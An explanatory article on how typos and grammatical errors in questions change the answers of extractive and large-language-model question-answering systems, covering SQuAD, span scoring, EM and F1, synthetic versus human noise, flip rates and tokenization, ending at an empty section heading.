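# Typos and grammatical errors in questions: how they change the answers of question-answering models

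## How a model answers a question about a passage

Question answering is the part of natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language) that deals with replies to questions in ordinary words. Chatbots do this, as do search engines that return a date instead of a list of links. People who use these systems sometimes drop a letter, hit a neighboring key, or leave out an article. Another person would usually still understand the question, but a model may give a different answer. Researchers have studied when and why this happens since the late 2010s. They have also studied cases where a model wrongly keeps its answer after the meaning of the question changes.

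Most of the early experiments used reading comprehension, the task of answering a question from a given passage, and in particular extractive question answering, where the answer is a stretch of words copied from the passage. This format suits experiments because a program can mark the answers and the passage can stay fixed. If researchers change only the question, any change in the answer must come from that edit.

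### From the question to a span of words

*Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). The passage, from the Wikipedia article on the Ottoman Empire, states that at the beginning of the 17th century "the empire contained 32 provinces and numerous vassal states". The question is "How many provinces did the Ottoman empire contain in the 17th century?" and the answer is the span "32".

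In principle, the answer could be any run of consecutive words in the passage. *QANet* (Yu, Dohan and colleagues, 2018) reports that a SQuAD paragraph typically has around 250 tokens (words and punctuation marks), and a text of that length contains 31,375 different runs. Models give each token one score as a possible start of the answer and another as a possible end, then look for the best pair. This takes 500 scores instead of a separate score for every run.

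The version in Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, is the simplest to write down. The model takes in the question and the passage as one sequence, with a marker between them, and computes for each token *i* a list of numbers, the vector $T_i$, which depends on all the other tokens in the sequence. Training on questions adds only two more vectors, $S$ for starts and $E$ for ends. The probability that the answer starts at token *i* is

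$$P_{\text{start}}(i) = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S \cdot T_j}}$$

and the probability for the end has the same form, with $E$ in place of $S$. A span from *i* to *j* scores $S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j$, and the model returns the highest-scoring span whose end does not come before its start. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) has the same rule in shorter notation, $s_i + e_j$. Older models multiply the start probability by the end probability. That picks the same span, since the denominators are equal for every candidate.

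Suppose the start score is 6 at "32" and 2 at "provinces", and the end score is 5 at "32" and 4 at "provinces". Then "32" scores 11, "32 provinces" scores 10, and the model answers "32". Every $T_i$ depends on the question, so misspelling a word in the question shifts all the scores a little. If the end score at "provinces" rises to 5.5 and the other scores stay almost the same, "32 provinces" scores about 11.5 and becomes the answer. A larger shift might give "17th" the highest score, which would be a wrong answer. If the scores shift but "32" still has the highest, the answer stays the same. Whether a typo changes the answer therefore depends on both the size of the shift and the margin between the two highest-scoring spans.

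### SQuAD 1.1 and SQuAD 2.0

For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected 107,785 questions on paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Paid online workers wrote the questions and highlighted each answer in the paragraph. The researchers encouraged them to use their own words and disabled copy and paste, so the questions are often worded differently from the passage. Other workers supplied at least two more answers to each development and test question. Version 1.1 of the dataset became the standard benchmark.

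Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) point out in *Know What You Don't Know* that because every question in SQuAD 1.1 has its answer in the passage, a model can pick the span that seems most related to the question without checking that the passage supports it. Their SQuAD 2.0 keeps the old questions and adds 53,775 that the passage cannot answer, each written so that the paragraph contains a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph on American conservation law mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, and then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" and the plausible wrong answer is the name of the Act. The best type of model they tested scored 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1 and 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0 (on the F1 measure explained below), while people scored 89.5 on SQuAD 2.0. About half of the models' wrong answers to unanswerable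 questions exactly matched the plausible wrong answer.

A model for SQuAD 2.0 needs a way to abstain. Devlin and colleagues scored "no answer" at a special token that opens the sequence, and let the model answer only if the best span beat that score by a set threshold. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) instead trained a separate classifier to predict whether the question has an answer. With either design, a spelling error can also make the model decline a question that it would otherwise have answered correctly.

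### Exact match and F1

Two measures appear in nearly every experiment on SQuAD. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit to answers that share only some words with a reference answer. Both ignore punctuation and the articles *a*, *an* and *the*.

Take the reference "Santa Clara Marriott" and the prediction "Santa Clara Marriott hotel". EM gives 0. For F1, three of the four predicted words are in the reference, so precision is 3/4; all three reference words are in the prediction, so recall is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

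$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 1}{0.75 + 1} \approx 0.86$$

When a question has several reference answers, the evaluation keeps the highest F1 among them, then averages over all questions. Scores usually appear as percentages, so 0.86 becomes 86. In SQuAD 2.0, a model scores 1 on an unanswerable question if it abstains and 0 if it answers. A program that always abstains therefore gets 48.9 F1 on the test set, which is the baseline for judging low scores.

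People do not score 100 on these measures. In the original test set, one person's answers scored 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1 against other people's. The mismatches arose mostly because one person included a phrase that another left out, such as "movement of the monsoon trough" against "monsoon trough". Models make similar errors. *Comparative Analysis of Neural QA models on SQuAD* (Wadhwa, Chandu and Nyberg, 2018) compared five models and found many predictions that were a few words too long or too short, and some that were right in substance but failed EM because of a unit of measurement.

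A typo that moves the end of the answer by one word lowers EM on that question by a full point and F1 by perhaps a seventh of a point, though a user would hardly notice the change. F1 can also give a wrong answer too much credit. Wadhwa and colleagues quote a question about one of Europe's largest music schools, whose answer is "Fryderyk Chopin University of Music". A model that replied "Medical University of Warsaw", another school in the same passage, would get an F1 of 0.44 because both names contain "University" and "of".

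### Three generations of models

The models in these experiments fall into three generations. Recurrent and convolutional readers, from about 2016 to 2018, learned the task largely from SQuAD itself, with ready-made word vectors as input. The best known is BiDAF, introduced in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016) and built around a table of similarities between every passage word and every question word. BiDAF is recurrent, meaning that it processes the text one word after another. DrQA, by Chen and colleagues, is also recurrent, and it tags each passage word that appears in the question. QANet, by Yu and colleagues, replaced recurrence with convolution (which combines neighbouring words) and self-attention (which relates every word to every other) and trained 3 to 13 times faster.

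Pretrained encoders learn from large amounts of ordinary text before they train on question answering. BERT learns mainly by predicting hidden tokens from the words on both sides. It then trains on SQuAD, and its best version, a combination of several models, reached 93.2 F1 on the 1.1 test set, compared with a human score of 91.2. RoBERTa keeps BERT's architecture but trains longer on about ten times as much text.

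Large language models, such as those behind today's chatbots, write their answers one token at a time. They don't need start and end scores, and they often don't need a passage. The older measures are also poorly suited to scoring their answers. Such a model might answer the Ottoman question with "The empire contained 32 provinces", which is correct but gets an EM of 0 and an F1 of 0.4 against the reference "32".

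### Errors in the question and two ways to fail

Researchers have no agreed definition of a misspelling. In their survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) note that linguists distinguish errors, which come from not knowing the language well enough, from mistakes, which come from tiredness or carelessness. A model receives only the characters and cannot tell the two apart, so the form of a misspelling matters more here than its cause.

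A typo is a slip in typing that inserts, deletes, replaces or swaps characters, as in "How many provnces did the Ottoman empire contain in the 17th century?" A grammatical error is a wrong, missing or misplaced word form, function word (such as an article, preposition or auxiliary) or punctuation mark that leaves the question understandable, as in "How many province did Ottoman empire contain in 17th century?" Some errors could be either, such as an extra letter that turns "contain" into "contains", depending on whether the writer mistyped the word or chose the wrong form.

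The other two terms describe the model's behaviour. Oversensitivity means that the answer changes although the meaning of the question has not. For example, a model might answer "32" to the original question but "17th" to "How many provicnes did the Ottoman empire contain in the 17th century?" Overstability means that the answer stays the same although the meaning of the question has changed or been lost. An overstable model might still answer "32" to "How many provinces did the Ottoman empire lose in the 17th century?", which the passage doesn't answer.

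Jia and Liang (2017), who misled reading models by adding a sentence to the passage, argued in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* that image classifiers are oversensitive to tiny changes in a picture that no person would notice, while reading models are overstable. In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) tested dialogue systems for both problems. They made edits that should not change the reply, such as dropping "the" from "Ben ate the carrot", and edits that should, such as turning "install" into "uninstall". Some of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 resemble the second kind of edit. In a sample of 100, an antonym made the question unanswerable in 20 cases and a negation in 9.

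A model can have both faults at once. If its answer to the Ottoman question depends mostly on "how many" and "provinces", a typo in "provinces" may change the answer, while replacing "contain" with "lose" leaves it unchanged.

### Clean test questions and hurried users

SQuAD's questions come from workers who had about four minutes for each paragraph and whose job was to write good questions. As Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *NoiseQA*, real users type fast, speak to an assistant, or ask in another language and rely on a translation program, and each of these methods introduces errors. When one of their volunteers retyped "What has a Lama determined to do?", the result was "WHat has a Lama determied to do?" A speech recogniser turned the same question into one about a llama, and in another question it transcribed the Panthers, an American football team, as "Santa's".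 Many people cannot avoid these methods, since users with visual or motor impairments often depend on voice input, and speakers of most of the world's languages need translation to ask an English system a question in their own language. A high score on SQuAD therefore did not show how well a model would serve them.

The problem appeared first in machine translation. According to Sperduti and Moreo, most text on the web was fairly well edited until about 2010, and work on misspellings mostly meant building tools to correct them. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) was among the papers that revived interest. Belinkov and Bisk corrupted French, German and Czech sentences and had neural systems translate them into English. They measured the results with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a human one. One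 German system scored 34.8 on clean text. Its score fell to 9.3 when a program swapped two neighbouring letters in every word of four letters or more, and to 6.4 when the program replaced one letter in each word with that of an adjacent key. On misspellings that people had really made, taken from collections of corrected text, it scored 14.0. A German speaker had no trouble reading a scrambled paragraph that the systems could not translate properly.

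Nobody misspells every word, so the lowest of these figures overstate the everyday damage. But Belinkov and Bisk also found substantial losses when only a small share of words was corrupted. A spelling checker recovered only part of the loss. On German text with natural errors, it raised Google Translate's score from 18.6 to 25.0, compared with 38.7 on clean text. On Czech, it lowered the score slightly.

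An extractive model copies its answer from the passage. Ravichander and colleagues deliberately left the passages clean, since users write only the question. A misspelt question word can harm the answer only if it changes the scores for where the answer starts and ends enough for another span to score highest. Translation is a harsher test than question answering because the system has to translate each misspelt word.

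## How errors are put into questions and changed answers are counted

Researchers put errors into questions and count changed answers in many ways, and the results depend heavily on these choices. BERT's F1 score, for example, fell 11 points with one set of typos and 3 points with another on the same questions.

### Errors made by a program

The easiest method is to have a program edit letters at random. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a study of language models on legal questions, chooses among three edits with equal probability. Deleting a letter turns "legal" into "lgal", swapping two letters gives "elgal", and hitting an adjacent key gives "lehal".

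Many programs only replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, since a finger that misses its key usually lands nearby. In NoiseQA, Ravichander and colleagues gave each word of a question a 25% chance of such an error, with the replacement letter always from the same row of keys. "What has a Lama determined to do?" became "Wjat has a Lsma determined yo do?"

A program can produce any number of such errors, but they may not resemble what people type. Ravichander and colleagues read 150 questions from the website Yahoo! Answers and set aside deliberate spellings such as "thanx". They judged only 31 of the remaining 124 errors to be typing slips. The largest group, 55 errors, involved apostrophes ("its" for "it's"), which the writers may have believed were right. Most of the slips were missing letters (10) or swapped adjacent letters (9), and only one came from hitting a neighbouring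 key ("if" for "of"). The sample is small, but it suggests that neighbouring-key errors, the kind laboratory programs produce most often, are uncommon in real questions.

### Errors made by people

A program can make more realistic errors by replacing words in a question with misspellings from Wikipedia's list of common English misspellings. Ravichander and colleagues wanted typing slips only, so they kept errors that a slip on a keyboard could explain, such as "adn" for "and". They removed those that sound like the correct word, such as "artical" for "article", because the writer may not know the spelling. Filtering the 4,518 entries left 1,742 misspellings of 1,489 words. On a sample of 100 entries, the filter agreed with human judgement 83% of the time. When they put these errors into the 2,716 SQuAD questions that contained a listed word, BERT's F1 fell by 6.1 points to 78.6.

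People made these errors in other texts, and a program puts them into the questions. Ravichander and colleagues class this as synthetic noise too, because the program determines which question gets an error and how many words it affects.

Three people retyped SQuAD questions to produce natural noise. They could see the original question but not their own typing, so they could not correct their mistakes. Seeing the original also kept them from misspelling names they did not know. Of the retyped questions, 51.6% differed from the original by at least one character and 25.7% by at least two. This method captures typing slips but not errors that come from not knowing the correct form, which made up most of the errors on Yahoo! Answers.

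Another source of errors is the people who write a dataset's questions. *SberQuAD* (Efimov, Chertok and colleagues, 2019) describes a Russian counterpart of SQuAD that the bank Sberbank created for a competition in 2017. Paid workers wrote its questions, and some of their errors stayed in. For instance, one worker left a letter out of the Russian word for "which". A spelling checker flagged 2,646 of the 45,328 training questions and 287 of the 5,036 test questions, or 5.7% of the test set. The researchers checked 200 questions by hand and put the checker's precision at 0.62, so about four in ten of its alarms were false. Many of these were rare words or acceptable variants.

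All five neural models did worse on the flagged questions. BERT scored 81.1 F1 on them and 85.0 on the rest. The gap was smallest for DocQA, at 2.1 points, and largest for DrQA, at 7.9.

These gaps are hard to interpret because the flagged questions have no clean versions to compare them with. A worker who misspells a word may also write a vaguer question, and a rare word flagged by mistake may be hard for the model too. But the correctly spelt questions among the flagged ones probably make the effect of real misspellings look smaller than it is. The researchers also examined 100 questions on which every model scored zero. Six contained misspellings, which is close to the flagged share of the whole test set, so misspelling does not seem to be a major cause of complete failure. Vague questions and faulty reference answers were much more common.

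### How MulTypo imitates a typist

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to generate realistic human errors with a program. Their generator, MulTypo, includes the keyboard layouts of twelve languages.

1. The user sets a typo rate between 0 and 1. The program multiplies it by the number of words and rounds the result to get the number of typos.
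2. The program picks a word at random, with a probability proportional to the square root of its length:

$$P(w) = \frac{\sqrt{|w|}}{\sum_{w'} \sqrt{|w'|}}$$

3. It picks a position in the word. The first letter has a weight of 0, so it never changes. The second letter has a weight of 0.1, the last has 0.2, and the weights rise evenly in between.
4. It picks one of four operations. Replacement, deletion and transposition (swapping two neighbouring letters) each have a probability of 28.25%, and insertion has 15.25%. Replacement and insertion use the key directly to the left or right. A swap can only happen between letters that a ten-finger typist types with different hands, since such errors often arise when one hand gets ahead of the other.
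5. It checks that the edit has really changed the word and does not undo an earlier edit. Then it halves the word's weight, so that errors spread over the text, and returns to step 2 until it has made enough typos or has failed too many times.

These settings follow earlier research on typing, which found that long words have more errors, that errors at the start of a word are rare, and that insertions are less common than the other three types. MulTypo doesn't change numbers, whether written as digits or words, because a typo there could change the problem itself.

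The question "How many provinces did the Ottoman empire contain in the 17th century?" has twelve words, so a typo rate of 10% gives one typo. The program skips "17th" and weights each of the other eleven words by the square root of its length. These weights add up to about 23.7, so "provinces", with nine letters and a weight of 3, has a 13% chance of being picked, while "in" has a 6% chance. If the program picks "provinces" and a swap, it can produce "provicnes", because the right hand types *n* and the left hand types *c*, but not "provincse", because the left hand types both *e* and *s*.

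The researchers tested whether the typos look human by corrupting 30 sentences in each language, half with MulTypo and half with a simpler program that makes the same four kinds of edit but ignores the keyboard. At least 15 people per language judged whether the typos in each sentence looked natural. English readers found an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the other 15. MulTypo did significantly better in eleven of the twelve languages. The exception was Arabic, where readers found an average of 6.0 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 6.6 from the simpler program.

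Even in English, readers rejected a third of MulTypo's sentences. One reason is that ten of every fifteen sentences had a typo rate of 40% or 70%, and ratings fell as the rate rose. MulTypo also imitates typing on physical keyboards but not on phones, where people make different errors and software corrects some of them. Still, the two programs differ in their effect on models as well as on readers. At a typo rate of 40%, a small Gemma model scored 42.7 on maths problems with MulTypo's errors and 26.0 with the simpler program's.

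### The same questions from a program and from typists

In NoiseQA, Ravichander and colleagues produced both synthetic and natural typos from the same 1,190 questions of the SQuAD 1.1 development set, so the two can be compared directly. They tested four models trained on clean questions: BiDAF, BiDAF-ELMo (a version whose word vectors depend on the sentence), BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives EM and F1 for BERT and RoBERTa.

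| Model | Clean questions | Errors from a program | Retyped by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 72.8 / 84.7 | 61.8 / 73.6 | 69.2 / 81.8 |
| RoBERTa | 72.4 / 84.4 | 65.0 / 77.0 | 70.9 / 83.4 |

Averaged over the four models, F1 fell by 11.1 points on the program's errors and by 2.4 points on the typists'. Much of the difference comes from the number of errors, since the program corrupted about 25% of the words and the typists about 9%. But if the drop were proportional to the number of corrupted words, the typists' errors would have lowered F1 by about 4 points. Either each additional error does more harm than the last, or human errors are less harmful than the program's. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

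The average loss of 2.4 points also includes many questions without errors. The typists reproduced 48.4% of the questions exactly, and these models always give the same answer to the same text. The whole loss therefore comes from the other 51.6%, where it averages about 4.6 points. Ravichander and colleagues also found, by corrupting only certain kinds of word, that errors in some words lower the score much more than errors in others.

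RoBERTa ranked first on both sets, followed by BERT, BiDAF-ELMo and BiDAF. The order was the same on questions that had passed through a speech recogniser or a translation program. Ravichander and colleagues concluded that synthetic errors exaggerate the loss but can still help someone choose between models when natural errors are not available.

Scores on clean questions are a worse guide to how models rank on questions with errors. BERT scored 0.2 points higher than RoBERTa on clean questions but 3.3 points lower on questions with the program's errors and 1.5 points lower on those with the typists' errors. Rankings of language models can also change. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, cites a benchmark from the same year in which a single meaning-preserving edit reversed the order of two models in 63% of cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* also reports preliminary signs, from a small sample,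 that typos can change which model ranks first.

### Accuracy drop, relative drop and flip rate

The most common measure is the accuracy drop, the difference between the score on clean questions and the score on corrupted ones. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, write it for a model $f$, a set of questions $D$ and an edit $\delta$ as

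$$\Delta\text{Acc} = \text{Acc}(f, D) - \text{Acc}(f, \delta(D))$$

The relative drop is this difference divided by the clean score. If a model falls from 85% to 82%, its accuracy drop is 3 points and its relative drop is 3.5%. The two measures can support different conclusions. Zhao and colleagues report that a 10% typo rate lowered the smallest Gemma model's score by 9.9% and the largest's by 3.7% in relative terms, and they take this as a sign that larger models are more robust. But the smallest model started from a much lower score, and the two scores fell by almost the same number of points, about 2.4 and 2.3.

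Neither measure shows how many answers changed. Suppose a model answers 850 of 1,000 clean questions correctly and 820 of the same questions with typos. It might have lost 30 correct answers and changed nothing else. It might instead have lost 60 and gained 30, because a typo can also push a model from a wrong answer to the right one. In that case at least 90 answers changed, three times the drop in correct answers. The model got another 120 questions wrong both times, and its wrong answer may have changed on any of them.

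The flip rate counts all these changes:

$$\text{Flip} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{q \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[f(q) \neq f(\delta(q))\right]$$

The expression in brackets is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree. In the example, the flip rate lies between 9% and 21%, depending on how many wrong answers changed.

Tran tested language models on multiple-choice science questions, replacing a word in each question with one that people often confuse with it. Accuracy barely changed for any model, but each model changed about fifty answers. Zhao and Yang put false health claims in front of medical questions and found that two models each changed about 19.5% of their answers, but one lost 6 points of accuracy and the other lost 8. The model that lost 6 points switched from one wrong answer to another more often. False claims disturb models much more than typos do, but changed answers add up to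 a change in accuracy in the same way for both.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned the flip rate into a routine test. Their method, CheckList, borrows from software engineering the practice of checking that a change that should make no difference makes none. An invariance test edits the input without changing the correct answer, and the model fails if its answer changes. For SQuAD, they swapped two neighbouring letters in the question. A large BERT model that scored 93.2 F1 on the dataset changed its answer in 11.6% of cases. In one example, the passage gives the duty (a measure of efficiency) of Newcomen steam engines as about 7 million in their designs but closer to 5 million for most engines. The model answered "7 million" when asked about the "ideal duty" but "5 million" when asked about the "ideal udty".

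An invariance test needs no reference answers, so researchers can run it on questions that nobody has answered. But a model that gives the same wrong answer every time passes the test. The test also needs a rule for what counts as the same answer. A strict comparison treats "32" and "32 provinces" as different answers. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, which is one reason recent studies of language models often use them.

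Using the same questions in both versions also makes small effects easier to detect. In the example above, if the 850 and the 820 came from two different sets of 1,000 questions, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.3 points, and a fall of 3 points could be due to chance. Because the questions are the same, only the 90 whose answers changed between right and wrong add uncertainty, and the margin shrinks to about 1.9 points. Researchers often estimate the margin with a paired bootstrap. They draw questions at random from the test set, keep the clean and corrupted versions of each question together, recompute the difference, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much it varies. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) repeats the process 10,000 times for French text and finds that keyboard typos lower the scores of six language models by between 0.89 and 4.02 points.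 It also tracks the probabilities that the models assign to their answers. In one Gemma model, accuracy fell less with many typos than with few, although the probabilities got worse.

### Several misspellings of one question

A question can contain a typo in many places, and one version of it tests only one of them. Researchers can instead make *k* different versions of each question. The average-case accuracy is the share of all versions that the model answers correctly. The worst-case accuracy is the share of questions for which it answers every version correctly:

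$$\text{Acc}_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{q \in D} \min_{1 \le j \le k} \text{correct}(f(q_j))$$

Here $q_j$ is the *j*-th version of question $q$, and "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The minimum is 1 only if all *k* answers are right.

The two figures can differ greatly. Suppose each question has ten versions and a model fails each version with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. Its average-case accuracy is 95%, but the probability that it answers all ten versions of a question correctly is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. It therefore fails at least one version of about 40% of the questions.

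Real failures cluster on questions where the model's two best spans score almost the same, so they are not independent. If 10% of the questions are fragile and fail half the time, while the rest never fail, average-case accuracy is again 95%. Over ten versions of each question, almost every fragile question fails at least once, so worst-case accuracy is about 90%, instead of the 60% that independent failures would give. Researchers can't calculate the worst case from the average alone, so they have to measure it.

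Worst-case accuracy cannot rise as *k* grows, so it means little unless the researchers also report *k*. Some tests search for the most harmful typo instead of drawing ten at random, which can lower the score further. These tests help judge how a model would handle a deliberate attacker, but average accuracy is closer to what ordinary users will experience, because they do not choose their typos to cause harm.

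### Whether people can still answer

A changed answer is a fault only if a person could still understand the question. Si, Yang and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, which introduced AdvRACE, a harder version of the multiple-choice reading test RACE. One part of AdvRACE, CharSwap, swaps two neighbouring letters in a word but leaves the first and last letters in place. Applying this to every word made some of the text difficult even for people, so they limited the swaps to content words of four letters or more that appear in the question, or in the passage as well as in the question and its answer options. This altered 7.1% of the words. One question became "Everett was tyring to perusade Mr. Hanson to", followed by a blank.

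To check the result, Si and colleagues gave 50 altered questions to professional annotators, who could also mark a question as unanswerable. The annotators considered all 50 answerable and got 47 right (94%). They answered all 50 unaltered questions correctly. Si and colleagues attributed the three mistakes to misreadings of the original text rather than the swapped letters. With only 50 questions, the annotators' true accuracy on altered questions could be anywhere from about 84% to 98%, but the models' accuracy fell much further. BERT dropped from 68.5% to 48.8%. ALBERT, a relative of BERT and the best of the four models, dropped from 86.0% to 73.0%. The average relative loss was 20.4%.

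CharSwap is harsher than you would expect from its 7.1%, because it targets the words that link the question to the passage and also changes the passage. Its losses therefore can't be compared directly with those in NoiseQA, where the passages stayed clean.

Checking by hand is slow, so some researchers now use a language model to judge whether an edit preserves meaning. Tran asked Llama 3.3 70B whether 313 pairs of original and edited texts meant the same. It judged that the meaning was the same in every pair that differed only in layout, such as extra spaces, but in just 74% of pairs with edits to words (including typos, dropped function words and synonyms) and 15% of pairs with edits that Tran had designed to change the content. If about a quarter of the word edits do change the meaning, some of the changed answers counted as errors may be correct answers to a different question. The model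 may also be wrong about some pairs, since typos can mislead it too.

### Answers that change without a typo

BERT always returns the same answer to the same question, but language models usually draw each token at random from a set of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At 0 the model should always take the most probable token, and higher values make less likely tokens more likely to be chosen. A model that samples may therefore change its answer when a user asks exactly the same question twice.

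Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models each multiple-choice question ten times. They called a model consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B was consistent on 79% of general-knowledge questions at a low temperature of 0.3, and on 50% at a temperature of 1.0. The model's total score hardly changed between runs, averaging 64.5% at the lower temperature with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Larger models were much more consistent, and Llama 3.3 70B was consistent on 98% of the questions at the lower temperature.

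Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't always make a model give the same output for the same input. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini still gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with identical input, and in 57% with altered input. These figures count any difference in wording, so they overstate how often the answer itself changed, but they show that some of the variation is not caused by the edit.

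A small amount of randomness can produce many changed answers. If a model gives the right option 80% of the time and one wrong option 20% of the time, two runs on the same question disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). An experiment on typos with such a model needs a control in which researchers ask the clean question twice and count how often the answer changes. If 8% of answers change between two clean runs and 9% between a clean run and one with typos, the typos had almost no effect. If the second figure is 20%, the typos caused most of the changes.

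### A German test

Most of this work is on English, but *Robustness Evaluation of the German Extractive Question Answering Task* (Satheesh, Beckh and colleagues, 2025) tests eight models on 2,204 questions about German Wikipedia passages. Five were trained only on German and three on several languages. All eight copy their answers from the passage, as BERT does.

Satheesh and colleagues simulated typos by replacing a few letters in a few words of each question with neighbouring keys on a German keyboard. F1 fell by between 14% and 36% in relative terms. The best model on clean questions, a large German one, also lost the least, falling from 79.3 to about 68. A smaller German model fell from 71.1 to about 45. Changing a single letter in one random word of the question lowered F1 by much less, between about 1% and 7%. The same edit in the passage, outside the answer, never lowered it by more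 than about 2%. They suggest that edits to the question do more harm because a question is short, so each word matters more.

They also tested features of German spelling. Writing *ae* for *ä*, as people do on foreign keyboards, lowered performance by at most 3.5%. Typing the whole question in capitals barely lowered the performance of a model that ignores case, but lowered that of a multilingual version of BERT by 90%.

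Satheesh and colleagues' typo test only partly supports their conclusion that models trained only on German cope better with errors than multilingual ones. The two large German models lost 14% and 15%, but the other three German models lost between 30% and 36%, slightly more than the multilingual models, which lost 28% or 29%. Size or training data may explain the large models' advantage just as well as language does. The study also compares models with a penalty score that gives two points for any fall between 10% and 40%, so the best and worst results in the typo test would score the same.

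The researchers repeated four of their tests 25 times, including the deletion and insertion of single letters, to even out the effect of the program's random choices. They ran the typo test only once. They did not check by hand whether a German reader could still answer the altered questions, and they acknowledge that deleting a letter or a word may change the meaning. Some of the questions that the models no longer answered correctly may therefore have been impossible for a person to answer too.

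## What a misspelt word looks like to the model

A model converts the letters of a question into vectors, and the method it uses determines how much of a misspelt word the vectors preserve. Most models built before 2018 looked up whole words in a table, and some added information about the letters. Nearly all later models split words into pieces.

### Looking up whole words

The simplest way to represent words is a table with one vector for each word. DrQA and BiDAF used GloVe, a ready-made table that gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. Any word missing from the table gets the same "unknown word" vector. If the table lacks "provnces", the model in effect receives "How many *something* did the Ottoman empire contain in the 17th century?" The answer may still be "32", since "how many" calls for a number, but the input no longer specifies what to count.

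Common misspellings such as "recieve" do less damage, because word-vector tables built from web text include them. DrQA also tags passage words that match a word in the question, and a misspelling removes that tag. This may be one reason its score fell more than any other model's on SberQuAD's misspelt questions.

BiDAF adds a second vector computed from the word's letters. It slides small filters over short runs of neighbouring letters and keeps each filter's strongest response. With runs of three letters, "provinces" gives *pro*, *rov*, *ovi*, *vin*, *inc*, *nce* and *ces*. The misspelt "provnces" gives six runs, four of which (*pro*, *rov*, *nce* and *ces*) also occur in the correct word. Filters that detect those four runs respond as before, so the letter vector still resembles the original even though the word vector is the one for unknown words.

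Adding vectors for runs of letters seems to help only a little with typos. In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) trained two recurrent models to judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. One used GloVe vectors alone and the other added vectors for runs of letters. A single typo lowered the accuracy of the first from 85.4% to 79.0% and that of the second from 85.7% to 79.8%, so the letter vectors reduced the loss by about half a point. BERT fell much further, from 92.9% to 70.3%. However, Sun and colleagues chose the typos to harm BERT as much as possible, so the test overstates how well the other two models handle typos. In NoiseQA, where the typos did not target any model, BERT still scored higher than BiDAF on misspelt questions.

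### Cutting words into pieces

BERT has a fixed list of about 30,000 subword tokens, which includes common words, fragments of words and single letters. Fragments that continue a word start with "##". To cut a word, the tokenizer (the program that turns text into tokens) finds the longest entry that matches the beginning of the word, then the longest entry that matches the beginning of what remains, and so on to the end. "Inspire" is on the list, so it stays whole. Sun and colleagues changed it to "inspird", which the tokenizer cuts as follows:

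1. It looks for "inspird", "inspir", "inspi" and "insp". None of them is on the list, so it takes "ins".
2. "Pird" remains. "##pird" and "##pir" are not on the list, so it takes "##pi".
3. "Rd" remains, and "##rd" is on the list.

When "inspire" is misspelt as "inspird", BERT receives vectors for "ins", "##pi" and "##rd" instead of the one for "inspire". Six of the seven letters are correct, but the tokenizer does not match words by similar spelling.

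An extra letter at the end of a word often does less harm than a replaced one because the correct word is still there at the beginning. BERT's tokenizer cuts "robustness" into "robust" and "##ness", and "robustnesss" into the same two pieces plus "##s". Of the kinds of typo that Sun and colleagues tried on film reviews, insertions did the least harm and wrong keys did the most. They attribute the harm from wrong keys mainly to unusual strings such as "9wn" for "own". People can read some of these strings easily, such as Sperduti and Moreo's example "cl0sed", because the zero looks like an *o*, but a tokenizer compares characters and not their shapes.

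An extra letter in the middle of a word can make the tokenizer split the word into several pieces. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) shows that the tokenizer of the language model Llama 2 normally treats "development" as a single token but splits "develfopment" into "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment". Even an extra letter at the end can do harm if it makes another word, as when "plan" becomes "plane".

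Most large language models use byte-pair encoding, which works in the opposite direction. It starts with single characters and joins neighbouring pairs in a fixed order, which the tokenizer's designers derive from how often each pair occurs in a large collection of text. The effect of a typo is similar, but the exact pieces depend on the tokenizer. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how the choice of tokenizer affects language models, gives this example:

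| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | doctor | doc, ##tro |
| Comma | do, ctor | doc, tro |
| Llama 3.2 | doctor | do, ct, ro |

According to *TokSuite*, tokenizers that keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to typos. One wrong letter replaces a familiar token with an unfamiliar combination of smaller ones. The split changes less if the tokenizer already breaks words into small pieces.

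### How later layers put a word back together

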